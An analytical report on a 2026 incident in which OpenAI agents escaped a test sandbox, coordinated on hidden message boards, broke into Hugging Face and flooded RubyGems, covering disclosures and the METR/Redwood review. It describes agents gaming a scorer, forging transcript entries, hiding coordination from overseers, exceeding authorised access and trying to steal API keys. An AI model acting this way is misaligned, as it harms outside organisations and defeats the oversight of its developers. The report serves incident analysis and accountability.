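| Affected | Hugging Face; possibly partners and customers; no sign of tampering with public models | Hugging Face and OpenAI's own research environment |
| Still unknown | Which model; whether the agents reached customer or partner data | Findings "preliminary", with no list of open questions |
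| Advice to readers | Replace access tokens and review account activity | Apply for OpenAI's trusted access programme |

OpenAI filled the largest gap in Hugging Face's statement by identifying itself as responsible and explaining the motive. The models were looking for the answers to their test and had worked out that Hugging Face might store them. Hugging Face could not have confirmed this from its own logs.

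Hugging Face was more precise about what it did not know, and a customer could act on its advice. But its statement was also incomplete. It mentioned datasets and credentials but no source code, whereas OpenAI's August report lists four private code repositories that the agents downloaded and 41 Hugging Face servers on which they ran commands. Hugging Face may not have known this three days into its investigation. It did disclose the more alarming fact that the attacker had moved through several internal clusters, the groups of servers that run its services.

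One sentence in OpenAI's July post is misleading. Right after describing how the models got into Hugging Face's servers, OpenAI wrote that its security team "discovered this anomalous activity internally". The team had actually discovered agents attacking OpenAI's own network, six days after the intrusion at Hugging Face ended. OpenAI explained in August that the attacks on its own network played no part in the Hugging Face break-in. The July post does go on to credit Hugging Face with detecting and stopping the activity on its own systems, but a hurried reader might still think that OpenAI caught the break-in first.

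### How OpenAI presented its part

OpenAI titled its post "OpenAI and Hugging Face partner to address security incident during model evaluation". The companies were working together, but the title doesn't mention that OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face. OpenAI admitted this in the second sentence of the original text, though since late July nine bullet points of updates have come before it.

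In its statement Hugging Face apologised to users for any disruption. OpenAI's post thanks Hugging Face for its collaboration and contains no apology.

OpenAI stressed how capable the models were. It called the event an unprecedented incident "involving state-of-the-art cyber capabilities", reproduced a chart of AISI's test results, and wrote that the incident implied such abilities also work in real-world settings. That inference is sound, because Hugging Face was a working company with a security team, whereas nobody was defending AISI's simulated networks. The break-in is therefore better evidence of what the models can do than most benchmark scores. Defenders needed to know this, but such claims also help sell models.

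The emphasis on capability also drew attention away from containment. OpenAI said its primary lesson was that security and safety must keep pace with advancing capabilities. It described the test environment as "highly isolated" in the same post that explained how the models got out. Shah (2026) reported in *OpenAI rogue agent cyberattack prompts Hugging Face CEO to demand transparency* that security experts saw human error as a likely major factor, because OpenAI had not completely isolated the tests. OpenAI accepted part of this criticism and promised better monitoring of internal tests and stricter controls that would slow its research.

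OpenAI then argued that security teams need models like these to find weaknesses before attackers do and to repair them at machine speed. The case partly supports this. Hugging Face said that AI analysis let it do in hours a reconstruction that would usually take days, but it did not use OpenAI's models for this. It had first sent the attack logs to leading commercial models, which Forlini later identified as Anthropic's Opus and Fable. Their safety filters blocked the requests because the filters could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face then switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and ran it on its own servers.

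Trusted access is meant to solve this problem by giving approved defenders models that refuse less. OpenAI admitted Hugging Face to the programme after the break-in. Approval helps a company under attack only if it comes before the attack. That is a fair reason for OpenAI to invite applications, though an awkward one to give in a post about a break-in by its own models.

After the break-in, Hugging Face advised defenders to keep a capable model ready on their own machines. This advice also suited its business, since it runs the best-known site for downloading such models. Axios reported that the Trump administration was considering a ban on open-source models at the time. The incident supported Hugging Face's advice better than it supported a ban, because the company had just followed that advice itself. Hugging Face added that it was not arguing against safety measures on commercial models.

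### The forensic timeline and four more accounts

Hugging Face published its full reconstruction, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), with the date 27 July and revised it on 29 July, which may be why accounts of the case give both dates. Hugging Face had recovered about 17,600 actions spanning about four and a half days and grouped them into some 6,280 clusters. The Decoder's *OpenAI admits its autonomous AI models also compromised credentials on other platforms* gives two and a half days, which is roughly how long the intrusion itself lasted.

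The timeline answered the main question Hugging Face had left open on 16 July. The agents had accessed five customer datasets, whose names and files suggested a link to ExploitGym or a related benchmark, CyberGym. The only customer records they had read were technical data about searches on one of Hugging Face's services. Hugging Face concluded that the agents had broken in to steal test answers, which matched OpenAI's account.

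Most of the 17,600 actions failed. Adrien Carreira, who helped write the timeline, was struck by the agents' caution. Whenever they sent a destructive command to a cloud service, they set it to simulate the result instead of carrying it out. This supports OpenAI's claim that the models were pursuing a narrow goal and not trying to do damage. During the attack, however, Hugging Face had no way of knowing whether the next command would also be a simulation.

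The timeline is only a partly independent check on OpenAI, because OpenAI contributed to it. Hugging Face could verify what happened on its own servers and on the machine the agents used as a base, but it relied on OpenAI's post for the escape from the sandbox. The name of the package software through which the agents escaped, Artifactory, also came from OpenAI, in an update of 28 July.

OpenAI added seven bullet points to its post in that update. In one, it corrected an impression it had created, explaining that the "pre-release model" was an internal research prototype it had never meant to release. In another, it disclosed that the models had used publicly exposed credentials to get into four accounts on four other services during the incident. The models used one account to relay traffic and another to store data, and only read the contents of the remaining two. OpenAI said it would notify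 the owners of the services and had seen no wider effect on the services.

OpenAI already knew about at least one outside account when it published its first post on 21 July, but the post does not mention it. According to OpenAI's later chronology, responders had identified the account at Organization 1 as a base for the attacks by 20 July, and they found the Hugging Face credentials in files from that account. The omission fits the definition of selective disclosure, though OpenAI had a decent reason for a short delay because the account still held publicly accessible attack material that the company was trying to remove. OpenAI could have said that the agents had used at least one other company's service without naming it, but the public had to wait another week to learn this.

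The update also mentioned in brackets that the models had used "a few accounts" in other evaluations. OpenAI said it had found nothing else as severe as the Hugging Face break-in, but the remark was an early sign of a wider problem. By October the company had notified more than a hundred organisations.

Reuters reported on 28 July that Modal Labs, a cloud computing company, said the agent had accessed its systems. OpenAI had not named any of the four services, including Modal, and did not respond to questions about Modal, according to Fortune (2026). On 29 July, Hugging Face changed its timeline to say that the agent had not compromised Modal's own infrastructure. One of Modal's customers had left a program open to the internet, and the agent had used that program as its base. The correction was fair to Modal, but Forlini noted that Hugging Face made it quietly.

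### Demands for the agents' logs

The first post left many people dissatisfied. *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (Forlini, 2026) quotes Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member who directs a research centre at Georgetown University, calling for "far more details" so that others could learn from the case. She also wanted to know more about how AI companies use their models internally. John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder now at a competitor, asked for a detailed transcript and wanted to know whether the main agent knew about the hacking, or whether the agents it had delegated work to had drifted from its aims. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at Redwood Research, posted 13 points to investigate, including whether the two models had colluded.

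Some of the criticism went too far. The security company Penligent listed eight things it said OpenAI had not disclosed, including the models' task and why they chose Hugging Face, but OpenAI had outlined both on 21 July. By 24 July, however, neither OpenAI nor Hugging Face had given the exact dates of the attack. The first exact dates came from Wolf and from Reuters' unnamed sources. When journalists questioned Brockman on 23 July, he said little more than that OpenAI was still investigating. An OpenAI spokesperson then promised a technical report but did not say when it would be published.

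Clément Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, had at first praised OpenAI. OpenAI's post of 21 July ends with a statement in which he thanks the company for its collaboration, and Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) presented that statement as the other side of the story. His praise is good evidence that OpenAI cooperated, since he had little reason to flatter a company whose models had just broken into his. In the same statement, however, he said that no single company "working in secret" will solve AI safety.

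He then flew to San Francisco to meet OpenAI's executives, and on 25 July he made his requests public. He had asked OpenAI to release the agents' traces, the step-by-step records of what they did, so that "the entire research community can study what happened", according to Mint's *After rogue AI hack, Hugging Face CEO asks OpenAI for ‘radical transparency’*. He had also asked for $100 million worth of computing power to help Hugging Face's community build defences. The computing power would have benefited his own company, but that doesn't weaken his request for the traces.

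Hugging Face had already recovered thousands of the agents' commands, but answering Schulman's questions would also require the models' reasoning and the messages between agents, which OpenAI held. OpenAI had reason not to publish those records in full, because they would have contained working attacks and other people's credentials, and checking them all would have taken time. Edited excerpts could still have answered much of what Schulman and Greenblatt were asking.

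OpenAI confirmed the meeting and repeated that a technical report would follow, now "in the coming weeks". In its updates of 28 and 29 July, OpenAI did not promise to release the traces. On 29 July it announced that METR and Redwood Research, where Greenblatt works, would assess the models' behaviour and publish the terms of their engagement with their findings.

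## What OpenAI's incident report and the METR and Redwood review revealed and left out

METR and Redwood Research published the terms and findings of their outside review on 26 August in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt. OpenAI released its technical report the same day. The two documents run to 91 and 37 pages, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI had already disclosed, in its Black Hat talk on 5 August, that its agents coordinated the attack on a secret message board and that agents had used such boards in training since May. The two documents add what OpenAI's staff had noticed beforehand and what the agents wrote as they worked.

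### Three signals before the attack

The message board grew out of tasks that agents had no proper way to finish. On 12 May an agent in a training run needed a file it could not reach. It reasoned that another agent might have the file, and left a note on OpenAI's package server: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" The next day other agents came across such notes and began leaving their own. OpenAI had given them all the same login, so they could do this without breaking into anything. By 26 May some agents had found a way through the server to the open internet.

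Around that date, OpenAI writes, "an internal team" saw an agent using the message board and saw instances of forbidden internet access. The report gives no further details, including which team it was or whether the team told anyone, so outsiders can't tell whether the news stopped with that team or with someone more senior.

Missing this signal may have done more harm than missing any of the others. The board and the route to the internet were open during part of the training of the internal research model that later did most of the damage. Engineers replaced the server in early July, which wiped the old board, but agents running on that model had a new one within three days. Closing the channel in May might have kept the model from learning the habit, though OpenAI found that agents had occasionally improvised other channels during training.

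The alert of 27 June reached on-call staff who could have acted on it. They recognised that the agents were using the server as a message board and as a route to other systems, but they let the run continue. OpenAI does not explain why. The staff may have seen hacking as normal in a test of hacking. They also seem to have missed that agents had obtained administrator credentials for the server a day earlier, since OpenAI reports that finding only after the next alarm.

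Late on 4 July the agents' traffic overloaded the server and it went down. Responders looked into the outage the next day and found an unauthorised administrator account and programs the agents had installed. This time OpenAI took the server offline, replaced it, removed the shared login and paused a number of evaluations. It approved a restart on 7 July, and within a day agents were back on the internet through a different flaw.

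In July, the information reached people who could stop the tests, and they did so briefly. They had treated the outage as a software fault and repaired it, but they had not dealt with the agents' habit of working together. OpenAI says that the leaders responsible for incident response did not know at the time that the message board existed. Its on-call staff had identified the board eight days before the outage investigation, but this finding, the most important fact about the June alert, had not reached those leaders.

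OpenAI does not explain how. It says the August report focuses on technical lessons and that it is separately reviewing how it responds to such incidents. That is a reason for the report to include little about who told whom, but it leaves OpenAI to examine its own managers.

### What OpenAI admitted about training and monitoring

OpenAI is more forthcoming about how its models learned to behave this way. It reviewed millions of stored runs and found that training had sometimes rewarded cheating. In one case, an agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original, but it found a way to reach the original, copied it and was rewarded. Such cheating rose over the training runs that led to the incident. Attempts to probe the surrounding systems also rose in at least one run, although OpenAI's chart covers only "some part of training". The overall rate of unauthorised messages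 between agents stayed roughly flat, but more serious ones, such as those passing on data that agents were not supposed to share, rose sharply.

OpenAI had also trained the main model to be persistent and to collaborate with other agents. Both traits are useful in a commercial product, but they did harm in a test where many tasks had no solution. No model had produced a correct answer to 198 of OpenAI's 898 ExploitGym tasks (22%), and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board came from this group. The number of impossible tasks may be higher, since Wijk and colleagues cite an estimate by the benchmark's creators that 30 to 40% of the target programs cannot be exploited in the intended way. Models may have "solved" some of the impossible tasks by cheating, because OpenAI's scoring checked only the answer.

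OpenAI's main admission about monitoring is that it had automated systems to check the chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it acts, for signs of trouble, but used them mostly on its employees' coding agents and much less on research runs. OpenAI claims that its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face. That is plausible, because the agents wrote plainly about what they were doing. But OpenAI improved the system after it knew what to look for, and it doesn't report how many false alarms the system raises.

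An earlier alert would also have helped only if somebody had acted on it, and nobody stopped the run in June. A new rule addresses this more directly than better detection does. Staff who receive one of the most severe alerts are now expected to pause the activity if they cannot confirm within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

OpenAI's most reassuring claim is that the safeguards in its commercial products would have caught the behaviour. In a test it devised after the incident, running agents with the instructions and software of Codex, its coding product, reduced their attacks on forbidden systems by more than 99% in the best case. A second model that checks risky actions before they go ahead would have flagged most of the dangerous ones in each run OpenAI tried. OpenAI calls these experiments preliminary and does not say how many runs they included. It recommends that customers use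 the second model, but some may not.

The reviewers thought OpenAI's filters against cyber misuse would probably have blocked many of the actions, though they could not assess this under the terms of the review. This is probably true for most customers, but the filters did not protect Hugging Face because OpenAI had left them off for the test.

### How the reviewers worked

Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood spent six days in OpenAI's offices, over three visits, for the review OpenAI had requested. They had planned to spend two days there.

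Fortune reports that the review covered 7 to 13 July, and nearly all the records the reviewers saw date from that week. But the formal review period began on 26 June, when OpenAI believes an agent first gained administrator access, so it included the alert of 27 June. The terms of the review excluded OpenAI's safeguards, investigation and repair plans, and the reviewers saw only one transcript from before the server was replaced on 6 July. They therefore could not have established why the on-call staff let the run continue.

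The reviewers worked mainly from transcripts of the agents' actions and unedited reasoning. OpenAI first supplied about 80 and then some 200 more, which it had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. To check how complete the selection was, the reviewers tried to trace a random sample of messages from the board to the agents that wrote them. Most of those agents were missing from the transcripts. OpenAI repeated the check with a larger sample and concluded that the transcripts held roughly 30% of the relevant activity.

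OpenAI then invited the reviewers back and gave them 1,196 transcripts, chosen by a simple search for agents that had used the board. The reviewers already had some of these. They estimate that the final set of about 1,300 covers a little over 90% of what happened on the board. OpenAI deserves credit for this, because the reviewers had offered to publish on the smaller set with a caveat, and it could have let them.

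The reviewers also had the messages themselves, and they questioned nine OpenAI researchers in some depth. They could not run the main model, and OpenAI said it had blocked its own researchers from using it too. They also could not search OpenAI's systems and could only ask for more data.

The transcripts were far too long for three people to read in six days, so the reviewers had GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the reading, even though agents running on it had taken part in the attack. Sol tended to adopt the point of view of the agents it was reading about. In one case, it described an agent's malicious code submission to Hugging Face without making clear that the agent had disguised it. The reviewers caught some of these errors but expect that others remain, and they could not rule out that Sol had misled them deliberately.

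OpenAI let the reviewers describe their scope and terms freely, but it could remove any other information that was not yet public. The reviewers' private report had more than a hundred verbatim excerpts from the agents' reasoning. OpenAI allowed thirty in the public version, and the reviewers paraphrased some of the rest. They state that, except where noted, the redactions hid nothing else important to their conclusions.

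### What the agents did

About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on the main message board. About 700 of them later joined the attack on Hugging Face. Wijk and colleagues attribute roughly 95% of the agents involved in the attack to the internal research model and 5% to Sol. OpenAI's report contains none of these counts.

OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of separate agents and meant to keep them apart, but the transcripts show that those that found the board divided up the work among themselves. This differs from the arrangement John Schulman had asked about in July, a main agent with subordinates. One agent with a large remaining budget sent out hundreds of assignments. Others agreed to experiments that would probably ruin their own chances of passing, because the results might help the group.

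Agents often wrote that their actions were outside their task, but usually carried on. Over 90% of the 533 agents that had been active on the board for some hours before the attack quickly joined in. One agent recognised the activity as malicious and decided to stay out. Only three to six considered alerting a person or reporting the activity outside the group, and none did.

At least 96 transcripts contain forged entries. The agents had found a way to make a transcript show one command when they had actually run another. The forgeries that the reviewers found were all small, obvious tests, but more careful ones would have been harder to find. This makes the transcripts slightly weaker evidence. The reviewers learned of the forgeries only on their third visit, after they had the larger set of transcripts. Investigators who rely on an agent's own records will need a separate record to check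 them against.

### What the agents were after

In July both companies explained the break-in as a search for test answers. But the reviewers found that the agents could already produce the answers.

In an ExploitGym task, the agent has to exploit a known flaw in a program to retrieve a "flag", a piece of data that proves it has broken in. Within hours of starting the main board, agents had worked out how the benchmark generates its flags and could compute the right one for any task. They held back from submitting computed flags because, under the instructions, they would fail if they used any method other than exploiting the flaw, and they had concluded from a published paper about ExploitGym that the scorer would read their transcripts to check. Agents described themselves as "poisoned" once they had seen a computed flag, because they expected the scorer to find it in their records.

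The group therefore put most of its effort into learning how the scorer worked and how to fool it. Some agents hoped that Hugging Face held records of earlier ExploitGym runs that might contain clues. As far as the reviewers know, the agents were wrong about the scorer. OpenAI's version had no such check, and they could have got a perfect score by submitting the flags they had computed two days before the intrusion at Hugging Face. The mistake was reasonable, because the public version of ExploitGym does penalise flags obtained by another route, as a commenter pointed out on the forum LessWrong, where the review appeared as *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning*.

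The July explanation was incomplete but not false. To measure the agents' motives, the reviewers had Sol classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. It found an interest in the scorer in 97 of them and an interest in solutions or other agents' records in 89. When it had to choose a primary motive for each agent, it chose the scorer for about 60% and solutions or records for about 30%. The reviewers did not have time to check these labels carefully, and they note that the two motives are often hard to separate, since a record of an earlier run might contain both a solution and a hint about the scoring.

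OpenAI's technical report in August still described the models as trying to find or steal solutions at Hugging Face, although it mentions elsewhere that they tried to hide their cheating from the automated grader. OpenAI had seen drafts of the review by then, but the reviewers had not seen OpenAI's report. OpenAI does not explain why its account differs from the review's. It may have thought the distinction unimportant, because it classes both kinds of behaviour as reward hacking, which means earning a reward without doing the task as intended.

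The distinction matters for prevention because a developer that believes its agents are after answers will move the answers out of reach. That would have done little here, since the agents were interested in anything that might tell them how the marking worked, and some thought Hugging Face's servers might host part of the test.

Nobody could have used Hugging Face's logs to correct the July account, because an agent that downloads a benchmark dataset leaves the same trace whether it is looking for the solutions or for clues about the scorer. Distinguishing these motives required reading what the agents wrote beforehand, and only OpenAI had those records. This is a good argument for Clément Delangue's request that OpenAI release them. So far the public has thirty excerpts and some paraphrases.

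### What stayed out

OpenAI withheld details of how it had trained the main model, the exact number of agents it ran, and how much computing power each could use. Commercial secrecy is a plausible reason, since competitors would want this information, and the reviewers did not need it to reach their findings.

Neither document quotes the agents' prompt. The reviewers say that the instructions clearly limited the agents to one intended flaw, and one agent wrote that "the user only authorizes target server", so misunderstanding is not much of an excuse. It remains unclear whether the prompt expressly forbade agents to touch outside systems. According to the Astra system card, Astra attacked outside targets far less often when its instructions excluded internet use more explicitly, so the wording could matter a lot. OpenAI could have said whether the prompt contained such a ban without publishing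 the prompt itself, which a developer may want to keep private so that future models don't train on it.

Readers have only OpenAI's account of the months outside the review's window, including the training runs in May, in which the agents first built a board, and the attack on OpenAI's own network on 19 July. Some limit made sense, because a single week of activity took the reviewers six days and about $400,000 worth of computing, which OpenAI supplied free. A wider window could have delayed publication by months. But OpenAI could have commissioned a second review of the earlier period, and the documents mention no plan for one.

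More troublingly, OpenAI leaves unclear how the main model relates to its products. It stresses that it never meant to release this model, but also reports that on 25 July it stopped training and running "derivative models", without saying what they were or what it had planned to do with them. A different internal model, from the same family as GPT-6 Astra, carried out part of the attack on OpenAI's network. OpenAI says only that this model and Astra had different post-training, the later stage that shapes much of a model's behaviour. The reviewers could not investigate whether the main model had contributed to commercial ones, for example by generating their training data. Customers had good reason to ask, and OpenAI could have answered yes or no without revealing a trade secret.

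The end of the attack is also unexplained. At about 01:30 UTC on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped at the same moment. All eleven agents that Sol had ranked as the attack's chief coordinators had stopped by early that day. Wijk and colleagues suspect that some outside process shut the agents down, but they don't know what it was, and OpenAI's chronology doesn't mention it. If a person at OpenAI stopped them, someone was handling these runs a week before the company says it noticed anything. If a technical fault stopped them, the attack was cut short by chance, more than a day before Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents. OpenAI's system records could probably settle this.

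The most important omission is still the one from May. OpenAI could have described what the internal team did with its discovery without naming anyone or revealing anything about its models. The only apparent reason for leaving this out is the separate internal review, for which OpenAI gives no date.

### How independent the review was

METR had proposed broader investigations. Its Frontier Risk Report had already documented 44 incidents at the major AI companies, and on 28 July, the day before agreeing terms with OpenAI, METR set out how outsiders should investigate the most serious ones. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, the proposal's central questions were what "motives" drove the misbehaviour and how training and deployment had produced them. OpenAI let the reviewers examine the agents' reasoning but not how training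 had produced it. The terms also excluded the questions of whether the attack was part of a wider pattern and whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances.

OpenAI itself added the question of whether ExploitGym had contributed to the behaviour. The question was fair, and the reviewers found that the impossible tasks did contribute. But they could not examine the training OpenAI had designed, though they could examine the benchmark, which other people had built. OpenAI's report partly makes up for this by admitting that training had rewarded cheating, but the reviewers had no chance to check its account.

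METR took no fee, so its dependence on future access is a bigger problem than money. The reviewers acknowledge that worry about discouraging developers from inviting outsiders in again affected some of their decisions in drafting, editing and negotiating redactions. They also changed emphasis and tone in response to OpenAI's comments. They say they stand by their conclusions, and they deserve credit for disclosing these influences.

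One commenter under the LessWrong copy of the review argued that nobody should call it independent in any sense, since OpenAI could strike out text and decline to invite the reviewers next time. The commenter wanted a neutral body with the kind of access the National Transportation Safety Board has when it investigates plane crashes in the United States. Another reader replied to similar criticism by pointing out that OpenAI had let the reviewers return twice when their data proved inadequate.

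The reviewers could reach and publish answers unwelcome to OpenAI within their seven questions, so it goes too far to say the review was not independent at all. OpenAI had the right to remove non-public information, but the published review still included the finding about motive, which was non-public and contradicted OpenAI's own account. It also included the number of agents that joined the attack and the evidence that many of them knew the attack was out of bounds.

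The reviewers could not choose the questions, and none of the seven concerned the conduct of OpenAI's employees. The review is good evidence of what the agents did and fairly good evidence of why, but it provides no evidence for the company's account of when its managers first learned of the message board. To check that account, an investigator would need the power to demand messages and interview staff without OpenAI's consent, and would probably start with the team that saw forbidden internet access in May.

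## How outside researchers traced OpenAI agents to a German wiki and RubyGems

In the week of May 2026 when OpenAI's agents began leaving notes on the company's own package server, they were also flooding a public website called RubyGems. OpenAI confirmed this only in September, after outside researchers had used files that anyone could download to identify the agents as OpenAI's.

### An attack with no known culprit

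RubyGems is the repository where Ruby programmers download packages of ready-made code. On 11 May, monitoring software from Mend.io, a security company that helps protect the site, flagged more than 120 malicious new packages. Maciej Mensfeld, who works for Mend.io and belongs to the RubyGems security team, removed them. He then found a flaw that let the attacker open accounts in bulk, and wrote a fix. The attacker opened thousands more accounts before the fix went live, according to Mend.io's *Inside the RubyGems Supply Chain Attack*.

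RubyGems stopped accepting new users on 12 May. According to status messages that IsDown (2026) copied from the site, the attack had stopped by early 13 May and registration reopened on 16 May. Existing users could install and publish packages throughout.

Estimates of the attack's size differ widely. Researchers later counted more than 2,000 packages submitted on 11 and 12 May, while RubyGems said it had removed more than 500 malicious ones. Adlam points out in *RubyGems May Attack* that the first figure counts submissions and the second removals, so they need not agree. Mend wrote of tens of thousands of packages, but it published that figure before the clean-up had finished.

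Nobody could explain what the attacker wanted. Many of the packages collected public calendars and agendas from the websites of three London councils. The security company Socket suggested several explanations, including spam, a deliberate test of the site's defences and an automated scraper using RubyGems for storage. The last was nearly right. Mend inferred from the repeated interest in British government sites that somebody had planned the attack, but many agents with similar research tasks would also keep going back to the same sites. In its report on the suspension, The Hacker News (2026) said that no one knew who was responsible.

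People who had no part in OpenAI's experiments did the repair work. Mensfeld wrote on 12 May that his team had been working on it for hours. Mend described its help, including his work on the flaw, as part of its support for open-source security, but did not say how much time or money it took. Security companies were still cataloguing the packages two months later. OSV's *MAL-2026-8205* (2026), an entry in a public database of software vulnerabilities, records malicious code in a package called "oaifx9667097", whose first three letters are a common abbreviation for OpenAI. The entry dates from 7 July, two weeks before OpenAI admitted its part in the Hugging Face break-in.

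### The search that led to the wiki

After the news about Hugging Face, a group of researchers wondered whether other agents had left traces online. They published their findings as the Nightingale Collective, an AI safety non-profit. ICTbusiness' *OpenAI Agents Utilize Dormant German Wiki as Coordination Hub* identifies Sydney Von Arx as Nightingale's chief executive and her co-author Cormac Slade Byrd as a former quantitative trader. Another co-author, Thomas Larsen, helped write *AI 2027*, a widely read forecast of how AI might develop.

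The group asked Kimi K3, an AI model, which kinds of software might let a visitor leave text through a request that should only read a page. Its suggestions included early wikis and, when the group asked for examples, a particular wiki program (Willison, 2026, *OpenAI’s rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis*). This led the group to DSE Wiki, a German-language programming site that people had edited only 20 times in the past decade.

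*Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board* (Von Arx, Slade Byrd and colleagues, 4 September 2026) describes about 18,000 posts by AI agents, most of them on DSE Wiki. Other accounts give figures from 15,000 upwards. The agents used 3,700 different names for themselves over six weeks, according to Ars Technica's *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* (2026).

The agents had a timed task that involved looking things up on the web. They were supposed to be able to read websites but not write to them. They found a way to write and posted answers for one another, along with advice on getting around their restrictions. Their first posts, on 24 May, were lists of links, which a moderator removed as spam on 2 June. The agents made about 13,000 edits in the week from 16 June.

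The moderator of this volunteer-run site then spent days deleting pages. Gulf News' *AI agents found an abandoned corner of the internet* reports that the moderator deleted around 100 pages a day, while the agents added about 400. When agents noticed the pages were disappearing in alphabetical order, they made backup copies with names beginning with "ZZZ". Agents also replaced the wiki's front page nine times, and the moderator restored it each time.

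OpenAI disputed the word "hacking", according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1668*. The objection is fair for the edits, since anyone can edit the wiki. But Von Arx and colleagues also describe agents that tried to exploit flaws in the site and impersonated its moderators.

On 5 September OpenAI acknowledged that the agents were its own. It called the episode a case of misalignment, compared it to cases it had already disclosed and argued that the industry has no standard for disclosing such cases (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*).

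The researchers believe that somebody at OpenAI knew about the wiki in June. Visitors with links to known OpenAI web addresses looked at the wiki, and about a day later the agents' activity collapsed. It reached zero on 22 June and returned only briefly, on 1 and 2 July. A summary line attached to the researchers' page reads "OpenAI noticed and said nothing", but in the text Von Arx and colleagues call their account a best guess.

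The more cautious version is better. The collapse alone might mean only that the run had finished. The visits are harder to explain, because almost nobody had a reason to look at this wiki. Reuters' sources gave a date some weeks before September, which seems too late for a discovery in June. Both accounts could be true if the people who stopped the agents never told anyone senior, as happened that same month with the message board on OpenAI's package server. OpenAI's incident report to the European Commission about the wiki could help narrow down the date. The Commission confirmed on 7 September that it had received the report, but would not say when.

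### Volunteers find more sites

Within hours of the wiki report, Jonas Wiedermann-Möller, an independent researcher in Germany, posted links to more sites. He had given the researchers' data to his own AI agent and told it to look for the same odd names and repeated phrases elsewhere. He belongs to a volunteer group called Swarmchasers. By 10 September, the group said it had traced likely agent activity to at least 14 websites, according to Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026).

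Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI’s rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say*, reports that agents made close to 30 edits between May and July to a chemistry wiki that a high school teacher had built. Agents also exchanged more than 100 messages on simple text-sharing sites about a question on cancer statistics in Iowa.

Axios cautions that most of these finds amount to a handful of posts, that nobody has independently confirmed much of the activity, and that the volunteers had not traced most of the new sites to any company. The volunteers could read what the agents wrote but could not see who was running the agents. The RubyGems case had the same problem on a much larger scale.

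### The evidence that the RubyGems agents were OpenAI's

Wiedermann-Möller was also the first to notice that agents had probably uploaded packages to RubyGems. Kitts, Larsen and Von Arx, three of the four people who wrote the wiki report, investigated further and published *OpenAI agents carried out an undisclosed attack on RubyGems* (2026) on 11 September. They worked from the public packages and from conversations with the people who run RubyGems and RubyDoc.info, a separate site that produces documentation for Ruby packages. They found that agents had made RubyDoc's servers fetch the council documents and had then published the results on RubyGems as new packages. The earliest package dated from 5 May. The agents uploaded five more in late May and another 83 on 18 June.

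Kitts and colleagues relied on several clues to show whose agents these were.

The weakest evidence is that an AI seems to have written the code. The researchers ran some of the packages through Pangram, a program that detects AI-written text, and it classed them as entirely AI-generated. They acknowledge that this suggests a swarm of agents but does not point to OpenAI. Detectors can also be wrong, and many human attackers now use AI to write their code.

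The names point to OpenAI, but they alone can't rule out one of its customers. Hundreds of packages had "oai" in their names, 15 gave "oai" as the author, and one listed a contact address beginning with "openai". A customer using OpenAI's models might label test packages this way. A hostile person might also do it to put the blame on OpenAI, but that is unlikely, since someone who had planted hundreds of false clues would probably not have let them go unnoticed for four months.

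A third clue is that the researchers found 49 files that both the RubyGems agents and the wiki agents had accessed. An overlap of that size is hard to explain by chance, especially if the files are obscure. The packages also date from the wiki's busiest week. The agents could still have come from different developers if an outside supplier had sold the same set of research questions to several of them.

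The overlap also applies only to the agents that returned in June. According to the passage quoted in The Hacker News' *OpenAI Agents Linked to RubyGems Campaign That Gained RCE on RubyDoc Servers* (2026), the agents behind the May flood were after different files, mostly from British local government. Infosecurity Magazine doesn't mention that the 49 files relate to the June activity, so its readers could easily mistake them for evidence about the May flood.

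The main link between the May packages and the wiki is a shared method. The wiki agents had relied heavily on one web service to retrieve pages, and its name appears in 1,397 of the packages, or at most about two-thirds of the total. Anyone can use the service, so this is weak evidence of who was using it, but it does show that the agents in May worked in the same way as the wiki agents. The two groups were also doing similar research at about the same time. The wiki agents' first known attempt to edit a public wiki came on 11 May, the day the flood of packages began.

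The shared files and method connect RubyGems to the wiki, and only indirectly to OpenAI. Until 5 September, the case that the wiki agents belonged to OpenAI also rested largely on what they called themselves. About half of their accounts had names such as "OpenAIResearcher". Much of their traffic came from Microsoft's Azure cloud, but many companies rent computers there. If the names were misleading in one place, they could have been misleading in both.

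Once OpenAI confirmed the wiki case, the researchers only had to show that the two groups of agents were related. For this reason, Willison (2026), in a blog post that shares the researchers' title, *OpenAI agents carried out an undisclosed attack on RubyGems*, finds the similarity to the wiki agents the most convincing evidence. The confirmation also strengthened the clue from the agents' names, because it showed that OpenAI's internal agents tended to name themselves after the company.

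RubyGems said on 11 September that it could not tell from its own evidence who was responsible, according to Adlam. Hugging Face had been in much the same position in July. TechRadar's *RubyGems say OpenAI agents responsible for undisclosed swarm attack against its infrastructure* wrongly attributes the researchers' report to RubyGems.

OpenAI then confirmed that its agents had used RubyGems. It did not say how many of the packages came from its agents, so the public still has to rely on the clues to judge whether any particular package did.

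### "Benign tasks" and an attempt to steal keys

OpenAI said its agents had used RubyGems "to access the internet to carry out benign tasks and retrieve public information". It said this happened during a training run, according to La Opinión's *OpenAI suma otro incidente de seguridad tras el ataque de sus agentes* (2026). "Benign" is a fair description of the assignment, because collecting the agendas of council meetings is harmless.

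On 12 May the agents tried to obtain other users' API keys by exploiting a flaw that could make RubyGems give one person's key to someone else. An API key is a digital password that lets software act on behalf of an account. Anyone with a stolen key could have published a new version of the victim's package, which other people's programs might then have installed.

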